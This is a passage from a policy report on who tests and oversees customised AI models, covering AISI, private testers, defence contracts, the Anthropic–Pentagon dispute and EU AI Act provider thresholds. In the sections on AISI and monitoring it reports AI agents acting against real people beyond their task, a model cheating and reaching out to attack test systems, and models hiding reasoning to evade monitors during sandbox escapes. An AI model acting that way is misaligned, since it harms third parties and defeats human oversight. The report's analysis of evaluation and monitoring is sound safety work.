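A handover should therefore include the data mixture, the scoring programs, the results of failed experiments and every test case with its human judgement. Documents alone probably aren't enough. Before the engineers leave, the ministry's staff could try, without help, to retrain the model with a small change, run the full set of tests and find a fault that Mistral has planted. If they can't, the ministry needs a longer support contract or a simpler model.

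Customers still need to test after the project ends. Lacroix described a customer that builds a workflow from several agents and models, and finds a few months later that a newer model could replace some of them. The customer then has to run the new version on the same cases to check that nothing has broken. By then, the people who knew why each case was in the test may be working for another customer.

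They may also have left the vendor. VentureBeat reported that Devendra Singh Chaplot, who helped train several of Mistral's main models, left for xAI, a rival, shortly before the Forge launch. The article presented Forge partly as a way to keep the company's knowledge when people leave. Software can preserve a good training recipe but is less likely to preserve the reasons behind one ministry's choices, so the ministry needs its own record of those reasons.

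### What national institutes can offer

A government customer in Britain might ask AISI, the national AI institute, to test its model, but AISI has studied far fewer systems than customers would need tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable ones available, while Mistral alone advertises more than 100 custom models. The research covers areas that include cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, where customers would find dangerous abilities hardest to test.

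In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it is working with leading developers on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to mandate requirements for those developers. A customer could benefit indirectly if its vendor adopted better practices, but it couldn't rely on AISI to demand tests of the customised version.

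AISI's tools may reach more customers than its staff can. It has released Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it began to open-source other parts of the software behind its tests. Singapore's government-backed AI Verify Foundation also offers free testing software. These tools save customers from building their own test systems and can run inside a closed network. Someone still has to choose the questions, set the pass mark and work out why a model failed.

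Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they misused it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. Several of its teams worked on this with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI resumed most testing around the start of October.

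In another cyber test, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI says the model did no damage. A customer could easily make a similar mistake, and might not have an alert to warn it.

An isolated network, like the one that runs Phoenix, would stop an agent from reaching strangers on the internet, but it wouldn't protect the customer's own records. If a ministry has no realistic copy of its case files and tests an agent on the live ones, it could lose or alter them during a test meant to prevent such damage. Building the copy may be the most useful thing the ministry's own engineers can do, and it takes no expertise in training models.

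### Why specialists find it hard too

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats oversight as testing before release, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. It draws on interviews with 25 experts about how well current methods would hold up. Monitoring has become especially important for agents, because their tasks are long and varied and no set of tests can cover them all.

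The usual approach is to have one AI model monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and often its visible reasoning, which is the text many models write while working through a problem. If that reasoning includes a plan to hide a failed test, the monitor can flag it before the agent acts.

Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning is becoming less reliable, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what the reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Other methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and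 colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

These results come from frontier models, and many customised models are smaller and less able to hide anything. For now, a customer with a modest model may find its reasoning fairly informative, but the customer's own training could change that. If the scoring program rewards only short, correct answers, the model may learn to write down less of its reasoning, and a customer that measures accuracy would see only an improvement. The customer could check for this by saving examples of the model's reasoning before and after each round of training and asking a person to compare them.

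Customers on isolated networks also find it harder to monitor their models. The monitor is typically a frontier model, which most organisations reach over the internet. An isolated ministry has to install a monitor locally, perhaps a weaker one, or use a copy of the model it wants to monitor. A copy could well share the original's blind spots. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood", so a customer can't assume that a monitor it buys will work.

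### Private testers

Private testers can fill some of the gaps. They range from security companies that sell automated red-teaming to research organisations such as METR, which investigated one of the recent agent incidents that AISI cites. They can work for a single customer and hire subject experts for one project. How much they find depends largely on what the customer lets them see.

A tester who can only send prompts can estimate failure rates and search for ways around the model's refusals. A tester who also has the customised weights can run many more attacks and check how easily further training would remove the safeguards. Access to the original weights lets the tester identify which weaknesses the customer's training caused, and the training data and records help explain why. A hosting vendor may refuse to share any weights, and a customer that runs its own model may not have the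 original weights.

Secrecy further limits who can test a model. Outsiders who test a police model may need security clearance and may have to work on the customer's premises with customer-approved software. They might be unable to show a failed answer to a colleague elsewhere. Defence ministries often have their own test bodies, but a civilian agency with secret data may find few firms it can use. The results usually stay secret too, so another customer with the same starting model could pay to discover the same flaw.

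Customers could reduce that waste by describing their models' failures to each other without including secret data. For example, two police forces could tell each other that users got past their models' refusals by falsely claiming official authority, without revealing any case files. The vendor is well placed to organise this because it knows which customers started from which checkpoint. It may be reluctant, since customers would also learn how often its models fail.

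A testing firm may not be independent either. It may hope for work from the vendor, or want the customer to hire it again after a favourable report. A fixed fee removes some of this pressure, but the customer may still be unable to tell whether a clean report means that the model is safe or that the firm didn't look hard enough.

The customer could check the testers' ability by asking the vendor to prepare, before the work starts, a version of the model with ten hidden weaknesses of varying difficulty. The testers would then examine this version alongside the real one. If they found nine of the ten weaknesses, the customer would have some reason to trust their report on the real model, but if they found only two, the customer could learn very little from even a reassuring report.

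## Defence and intelligence customers

Military and intelligence agencies often run AI models on classified networks that the vendor and most outside testers cannot access. The test results may also be secret, because an enemy could use a list of prompts that get past a model's refusals.

These customers also do lawful work that ordinary safety training discourages. An analyst who wants a summary of a captured bomb-making manual, or a cyber unit studying an enemy's malware, is likely to run into refusals. Removing those refusals makes the model more useful but more dangerous if the wrong person gets access. Someone has to decide which refusals to remove and check that the others still work, and defence customers have divided that job in quite different ways.

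### A special version trained by the vendor

Anthropic trains separate models, called Claude Gov, for American national-security agencies. These models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. An ordinary Claude model may refuse to work with a document because it looks secret, which is sensible when a stranger uploads a leaked file but unhelpful to an intelligence analyst.

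Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but that doesn't mean the results were the same. On classified material, the customer wants answers that might fail a standard test, so somebody has to decide which failures to accept.

Partners such as Palantir have built Claude into their work on classified networks, as Anthropic announced in 2025. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the US Department of Defense, says that once the model is in use, Anthropic has no access to it, cannot see how the department uses it and cannot monitor it. Anthropic can influence the model only before then. The government does its own "rigorous and multilayered" testing before deployment. Anthropic wrote the brief to show that it could not interfere with military operations, so it had good reason to stress how little access it had.

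That lack of access also makes the model harder to repair. If Claude Gov began to invent details in summaries of intercepted messages, the people who trained it would find out only if the agency told them, and the agency might not be allowed to share examples. Cleared staff can help, but Anthropic's Top Secret clearances took 18 months of vetting, and a testing firm that started the process today might finish after newer models had replaced the one it wanted to test.

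### Vendor safeguards around a hosted model

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of Defense on 27 February 2026 that keeps the vendor much more involved. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department, the models are available only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safety software around them, including classifiers it can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it will not supply models without safety training or put its models on edge devices, such as a computer aboard a drone.

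OpenAI rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It argues that its safeguards protect these limits better than a usage policy would, and criticises other AI companies for reducing their guardrails in national-security work. It has a point about enforcement, since a vendor that runs the classifiers has some chance of noticing a breach. But the text a classifier checks often doesn't show what a request is for. A request to match names with addresses, for example, could come from a payroll office or a surveillance programme. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask about the purpose, but only if the department let them see enough to recognise that the request was worth questioning.

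OpenAI also says it is confident that cloud-only deployment prevents its models from powering fully autonomous weapons. That claim seems too strong, because a model in a distant data centre could choose targets before a weapon is launched or while it stays connected. The contract adds some protection, but it bans using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI says that later changes to those rules would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. In the published clauses, only the directive on autonomous weapons is tied to a dated version, so this argument is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance.

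On 2 March, OpenAI and the department amended their agreement to ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. Those agencies would need a new agreement, which might divide the safety work differently.

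### A model the customer trains itself

DSO, the Singaporean defence laboratory, had pretrained models before it turned to Mistral. It is therefore probably one of the few customers with the skill, as well as the duty and the access, to do the safety work. Mistral's usage policy does not cover DSO's own machines, so DSO can largely decide what a model running on them should refuse. The drawback is that the same organisation may build the model, test it and judge whether the results are good enough. Defence laboratories seldom publish safety results, so outsiders can't tell how well this arrangement works.

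France may be moving the same way. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral for models, software and services, run by the ministry's defence AI agency and hosted on French infrastructure. This would give the ministry the control it needs to train its own models, but the agreement doesn't show that the ministry is doing so. If the ministry mainly uses Mistral's finished models, Mistral has already done the original safety training, and the ministry's main tasks are testing and monitoring.

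| Question | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement | Customer trains its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the model refuses? | Anthropic, with feedback from agencies | OpenAI, under a contract that permits all lawful purposes | The customer |
| Who tests it before use? | Anthropic, then the government | OpenAI. The department must also test any use in autonomous systems | The customer |
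| Who can monitor its use? | The government | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff, as well as the government | The customer |
| Who can repair it? | Anthropic, through a new version | OpenAI, which can also change the filters | The customer, perhaps with the vendor's help |
| What is most likely to go wrong? | Anthropic never hears about a failure | OpenAI sees the words but not the purpose | Nobody independent checks the work |

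### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic began working with the Pentagon in 2024, and in 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy, with an addendum for government customers, banned uses including lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon did not object to these limits when it began using Claude. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon insisted for the first time on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to loosen the policy but wanted to keep those two bans.

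In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Another disagreement worsened its relations with Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a later court ruling at length, describes how an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

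Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new wording. According to Anthropic's brief, Hegseth would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to commandeer Claude if it refused. The first threat implies that Claude is too risky to use, which is hard to reconcile with commandeering it as too valuable to lose.

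Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label but required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day, and later said publicly that Anthropic should not have received the label.

Negotiations continued for a few more days. On 4 March Michael, who was also the Pentagon's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the formal notice of the designation later that day. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and it cancelled the $200 million agreement.

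Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation that month and struck it down on 27 August. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, but it is not allowed to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

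The other designation has survived so far. It rests on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations made under that law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

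Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The court had not decided by then, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands for now.

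### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

The bans that Anthropic defended were contract terms. A usage policy is a promise by the customer and does not change what the model will do. If the Pentagon had broken that promise on a classified network, Anthropic could not have seen it, and Claude would have kept answering unless its training made it refuse.

A trained refusal works even when the vendor isn't monitoring use, but it can also block requests that the contract allows. A prompt usually doesn't show whether a strike is lawful or whether an officer will review the model's answer. A contract can set conditions on both, but it can't stop a request as it happens. If Anthropic had dropped the two bans, the Pentagon would have had permission for those uses, but Claude might still have refused some of the work.

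In his memo to Hegseth, Michael treated both kinds of limit as part of the same risk, citing Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

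The court is right that new versions matter. An army that kept the same model for years would fall behind, and every replacement brings whatever its vendor has trained into it. Testing reduces this risk, because the Pentagon can keep the old version until the new one passes. Tests would probably catch a new model that refused routine planning work, but they are much less likely to catch behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, whether or not the vendor intended it.

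At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, set aside the idea of a kill switch and said that the model would still be unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that opacity is not unique to Anthropic's models. Neither is unpredictability, which is a good reason to test every vendor's model but a poor reason to exclude a single vendor. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, presented the issue mainly as one of trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A contract that fixed Anthropic's restrictions for the whole term could have reduced that worry, though it could not have settled what a later version of the model would refuse.

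The ruling could also affect how other vendors train their models. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk if it might manipulate a product to deny its function, even if its motives are good. Refusal training arguably fits that description, since it makes a model decline some tasks. The majority did not say that every refusal is a supply-chain risk, and the law still requires the Pentagon to show that excluding a company is necessary to protect national security.

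Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. A vendor that took this warning seriously might train fewer refusals into its defence models and leave the rest of the safety training to the customer. That could work if both sides put the arrangement in writing, but it could be dangerous if the customer assumed the vendor had already done the training.

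### What American purchasing terms require

Hegseth's January directive gave the department 180 days to add the "any lawful use" wording to its contracts for AI services. OpenAI's agreement suggests that vendors can accept such wording and still keep some discretion, because OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" while keeping full control of its safeguards. These commitments could conflict if OpenAI's classifier blocked a lawful request during an operation. The department might accuse OpenAI of breaking the agreement, and OpenAI could point to its discretion over safety. A good contract would specify who can override a blocked request, how quickly, and who reviews the decision afterwards.

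Civilian agencies may end up with milder terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, published a draft clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms, including vendors' safety policies. A clause like this can cancel a usage policy, but it doesn't change what a model has been trained to refuse, so the model could still refuse some lawful uses that the agency's licence allows.

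Baker Botts also describes how the draft could make a company responsible for a model it did not control. A firm with 200 employees that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to certify that its AI supplier met every requirement, even if the supplier offered only standard online terms that the firm could not negotiate. Safety testing would raise the same problem if a contract made a small reseller responsible for a model whose training it had never seen.

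GSA published a revised version on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision pulls back from the broad licence and lets contractors keep trade secrets out of the documentation they must supply. The new title refers to safeguarding data, which is a narrower aim than safe behaviour. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

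### Who tests military AI

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated testing elsewhere in the department. The office mainly oversees large weapons programmes and was never likely to check every new version of a chatbot. But it is one of the few bodies whose job is to tell Congress when a system doesn't work, and it now has fewer people to learn how to test AI.

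Much of the practical work falls to the armed services and to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In one of the office's trials, reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for flaws in language models that might summarise medical notes or give medical advice. They recorded over 800 possible weaknesses and biases without using classified information. An agency could use the same method for other unclassified work, such as logistics or personnel, and reserve its cleared testers for classified work.

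The independence of the department's AI testers is also a concern. Since August 2025 the AI office has reported to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the negotiations with Anthropic. He therefore also oversees much of the department's AI testing expertise. Michael may keep the two roles apart, but a tester who finds a serious flaw in a favoured vendor's model should be able to report it to someone else.

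The January directive also limited the time for testing by aiming to have new models ready for the department within 30 days of their public release. That is long enough to run existing automated tests, but it leaves very little time to design new ones or watch how soldiers use a model in an exercise.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has had general rules on dependable AI, known as JSP 936, since November 2024. They apply from planning and procurement through to operation and disposal, and require defence organisations to put a senior officer in charge of using AI responsibly. The rules make clear who must act when a supplier's model turns out to be unsafe, which most contracts do less clearly, but the officer still depends on people who can design the tests.

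### Swapping models from different suppliers

Britain is also paying to make models easier to replace. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2 December 2026) announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British defence technology company. Arondite will extend Cobalt, a platform already used by the Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force. The armed forces will then be able to swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems.

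The Anthropic dispute shows why an army might want interchangeable models. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and such models could make a similar change much faster. They also give units a new way to deal with unwanted refusals, since a unit that finds one model too cautious can try another. That is cheaper than retraining, but if users always choose the model that refuses least, the platform will gradually lose safeguards without anybody deciding to remove them.

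Each time the ministry swaps models, it needs new evidence about anything that depends on the model's behaviour. It could reuse its test cases, its limits on what the software can access and its rules for human approval, but not the old model's scores. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, reveal secrets that the old one did not, or make more convincing mistakes. A monitor tuned to the old model may also miss problems with the new one.

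Suppose the platform offers five models for six tasks, which makes 30 combinations. At 300 prompts each, a full round of tests produces 9,000 answers. A program could score them overnight. If the tasks involve agents and a person needs ten minutes to review each record, the review takes 1,500 hours, or more than 37 working weeks. Each new version of one model adds 300 hours.

The ministry could save time by approving models for particular tasks in advance. A commander could then switch between approved models in minutes, while a model new to a task would need testing first. A tool that drafts supply requests might need only automated checks, but one that suggests targets should go through trials with the soldiers who will use it, on the equipment they will carry, because a model compressed to fit a small computer can behave differently from the laboratory version.

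Arondite seems best placed to run the same tests on every model, because its platform connects them all. But it also has a commercial interest in making models look easy to swap, so the ministry should set the pass marks and have its own scientists check a sample. Model suppliers should have to announce every new version, since a hosted model can change even if nobody at the ministry swaps it.

### When a military model has civilian uses

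European law does not require this testing for purely military systems, because the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. The Act's recitals justify the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for AI used in military operations. Those are reasonable grounds for leaving the subject to other rules, but the risks of a badly tested model remain.

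The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lends its logistics model to a civil-protection agency during a flood, the Act applies to that use, even if temporary. Under the recitals, whoever puts the system to civilian use must ensure that it complies, unless it already does. The Act also covers police work. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act from the start, although its military use can remain outside.

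This could easily catch a defence ministry unprepared. The French agreement with Mistral also covers public bodies such as the atomic energy commission and the naval hydrographic service, which do civilian as well as military work. A model that began as a purely military project could reach a civilian office in one of these bodies simply because a colleague asked for it. That office might then need training records and test results that the ministry had classified or never kept.

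The ministry could prepare by writing an unclassified summary of the model's training and limits while the people who trained it are still available. It should also keep a separate civilian version. A model trained to discuss explosives with cleared analysts needs some of its refusals restored before a flood-relief office uses it. The office would have to test that version with its own staff and the kinds of requests they make.

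## When the law treats the customer as the model's developer

The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, but most civilian customers in Europe have to comply with it. The Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, which can be the customer even if the vendor's staff did all the training. Few customers will become providers by accident, and most of those who do will have to complete paperwork but won't be required to train the model to behave safely.

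### Who counts as a provider

Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Public bodies can be providers, and so can organisations that give a model away. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an organisation that has another party develop a model on its behalf and then places the model on the market is the provider. A publisher that paid Mistral to pretrain a model and sold it under the publisher's own brand would therefore be the provider, even if it had contributed only money and documents.

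The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so customers would be unwise to ignore them.

Many customers never sell their models, but internal use still counts as placing a model on the market if the model supports processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that helps a benefits office decide claims would clearly qualify. A model that a manufacturer's engineers use to search old manuals is a less clear case, because the manufacturer might find it hard to argue that the manuals aren't essential to its products.

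In another of the Commission's examples, a model reaches the market when someone first copies it onto a customer's infrastructure. So if Mistral pretrained a new model for the imagined health ministry and installed it on the ministry's computers, Mistral might become the provider on delivery. But the ministry could also be the provider, because it had the model developed and uses it for inspections. Whose name is on the model would help decide between them. For joint projects, the Commission says the coordinator is usually the provider, although it may be the whole consortium.

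The model must also be general-purpose. The Commission's rough test is whether training took more than 10²³ FLOP and whether the model can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that can only do a narrow job doesn't qualify, however much computing its training used. Salesforce's wildfire detector would probably fail the test for this reason. A language model retrained on inspection reports usually keeps its general abilities, so it still qualifies.

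### The one-third test

Most customers build on a vendor's model, and the European Commission calls them downstream modifiers. It considers a modifier the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than one third of the computing that went into the original model.

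If the customer cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed figure applies. It is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

The guidelines describe the one-third threshold as an "indicative criterion" and call for a case-by-case assessment. A customer that used 30 per cent therefore can't be certain that it is not a provider, and one that used 40 per cent could try to show that nothing important had changed. Summaries often make the test sound automatic. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, describes the threshold both as a rule and as an "indicative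 criterion".

The test has not changed since July 2025. In May 2026 the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed translations but no revised text. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

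A customer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process the text and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* includes only the parameters that the model uses for each token.

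Suppose the health ministry starts from a 24-billion-parameter model that the vendor trained on 8 trillion tokens. The original training used

6 × (24 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training on another 100 billion tokens would use 1.44 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1 per cent of that. To pass one third, the ministry would have to add about 2.7 trillion tokens, far more text than its inspectors have written. If it had to use the fixed figure instead, about 230 billion tokens would be enough.

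| Tokens added | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of original training | Above one third? | Above the fixed figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2% | No | No |
| 100 billion | 1.44 × 10²² | 1.25% | No | No |
| 300 billion | 4.3 × 10²² | 3.75% | No | Yes |
| 1.25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 16% | No | Yes |
| 3 trillion | 4.3 × 10²³ | 37.5% | Yes | Yes |

If the ministry trains the model on between 230 billion and 2.7 trillion tokens, whether it becomes a provider depends on whether it can find out how much computing the vendor used for the original training. A vendor that keeps this figure secret could turn its customer into a provider. The gap between the two thresholds is wider for larger models, because one third of the original computing grows with the model while the fixed figure stays the same. The ministry should ask the vendor for its computing figure before training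 starts, since it can't choose to remain ignorant of it.

Phoenix shows how much this one number can matter, although the Act does not cover HTX's use of it in Singapore. HTX and Mistral trained Phoenix on roughly 1.3 trillion tokens. If the model's size stayed the same, the comparison depends only on token counts, and the project would have exceeded one third only if Mistral had trained the original on less than about 3.9 trillion tokens. That seems unlikely for a recent model. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion. But Phoenix would exceed the fixed figure if it had more than about 4.3 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model. A European agency that copied the project could therefore end up above or below the threshold.

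### When the vendor's engineers do the training

The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original provider changes the model. The European Commission treats any later development "performed by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it takes. So a ministry that hires Mistral's embedded scientists needs to know whether their work counts as Mistral's continued development or the ministry's modification.

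The Commission's phrase, read literally, covers the scientists because they work for Mistral. Mistral would answer that they act on behalf of the customer, as its contract provides. The guidelines don't discuss embedded engineers, but a footnote says that control of the weights may be an important factor and gives fine-tuning through a vendor's interface as an example.

Control of the weights is a sensible way to decide most cases. Amazon appears to keep custom Nova models on its own services, so it has the stronger claim to be their provider. A ministry that trains a model on its own computers can copy, change or delete the weights without asking Mistral, so it looks like the modifier even if Mistral's scientists ran the training. The hardest case is a model that Mistral trains on its own cluster and then hands over, because control changes only when the work is finished.

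| Project | Likely provider of the customised model |
|---|---|
| The vendor pretrains a new model, which the customer sells under its own name | The customer |
| The customer fine-tunes a model on the vendor's servers, and the vendor keeps the weights | The vendor, because this looks like continued development |
| The vendor's engineers retrain a model on the customer's computers, using less than one third of the original compute | Unclear. The vendor if this is its own development, otherwise probably nobody |
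| The customer's staff retrain a model on the customer's computers, using less than one third | Probably nobody. The vendor is still the provider of the original |
| The customer's staff do the same, using more than one third | The customer, if it sells the model or its internal use counts as placing it on the market |

If a regulator treated the scientists' work as Mistral's development, Mistral would have to keep its documentation up to date for the customised version. If the regulator treated it as the ministry's modification, and it stayed below the one-third threshold, probably nobody would have to document that version as a model. Mistral would still be the provider of the original, and the ministry would have no duties as a model provider. A contract that makes the customer the provider of every customised model may therefore give the customer a status that the Commission would not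 recognise and that carries no model-level duties.

If a customer's modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, both the customer and the original provider may have to comply with the EU AI Act's model rules, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Each would be responsible for its own part of the training, but the rules don't require them to agree on who tests the resulting model.

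### What the status requires

A provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A customer that becomes a provider by modifying a model has these duties only for the modification, so it must document what it changed and summarise the data it added.

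The technical documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model. But for an ordinary model, the rules set no refusal rate and do not require red-teaming. A provider could in principle comply by accurately documenting a model that answers every harmful question. If it released that model under a free and open-source licence and met the other conditions, it would not need the technical documentation.

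The testing duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A customer that meets the one-third test with such a model takes on all these duties and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

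The European Commission justifies this by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the systemic risk. This reasoning suggests that the vendor should foresee the effects of smaller changes and include ordinary retraining by customers in its own risk assessment. That would be valuable because the vendor could test a few typical kinds of retraining once and share the results with everyone. But Mistral classifies Large 3 and its recent Medium models as general-purpose models without systemic risk, so customers who build on them can't count on such an assessment.

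A model could also cross the systemic-risk line during customisation. Suppose a vendor trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the customer adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the line, but the customer's addition is only 22 per cent of the vendor's compute, which is below the one-third threshold for modifiers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards the Act's total. However, the Commission's rules for modifiers do not address a case where the original model was below the line and the customer added less than one third. The Commission could argue that crossing the line is itself a significant change in systemic risk, or it could designate the model individually.

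Providers of systemic-risk models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how the code divides the work inside one company. A provider that follows the code must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who gives independent assurance. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This internal division is not required for ordinary models. A custom project needs the same division between two organisations, which is harder to arrange. A ministry could still use the list in its contract, especially the part about resources.

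The model duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a customer starts from one of these older models, the vendor may not have finished documenting it.

One new rule comes much closer to requiring safety training. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, has banned marketing or putting into service an AI system designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The recitals list refusal training as a possible safeguard, along with cleaning the data and filtering the output.

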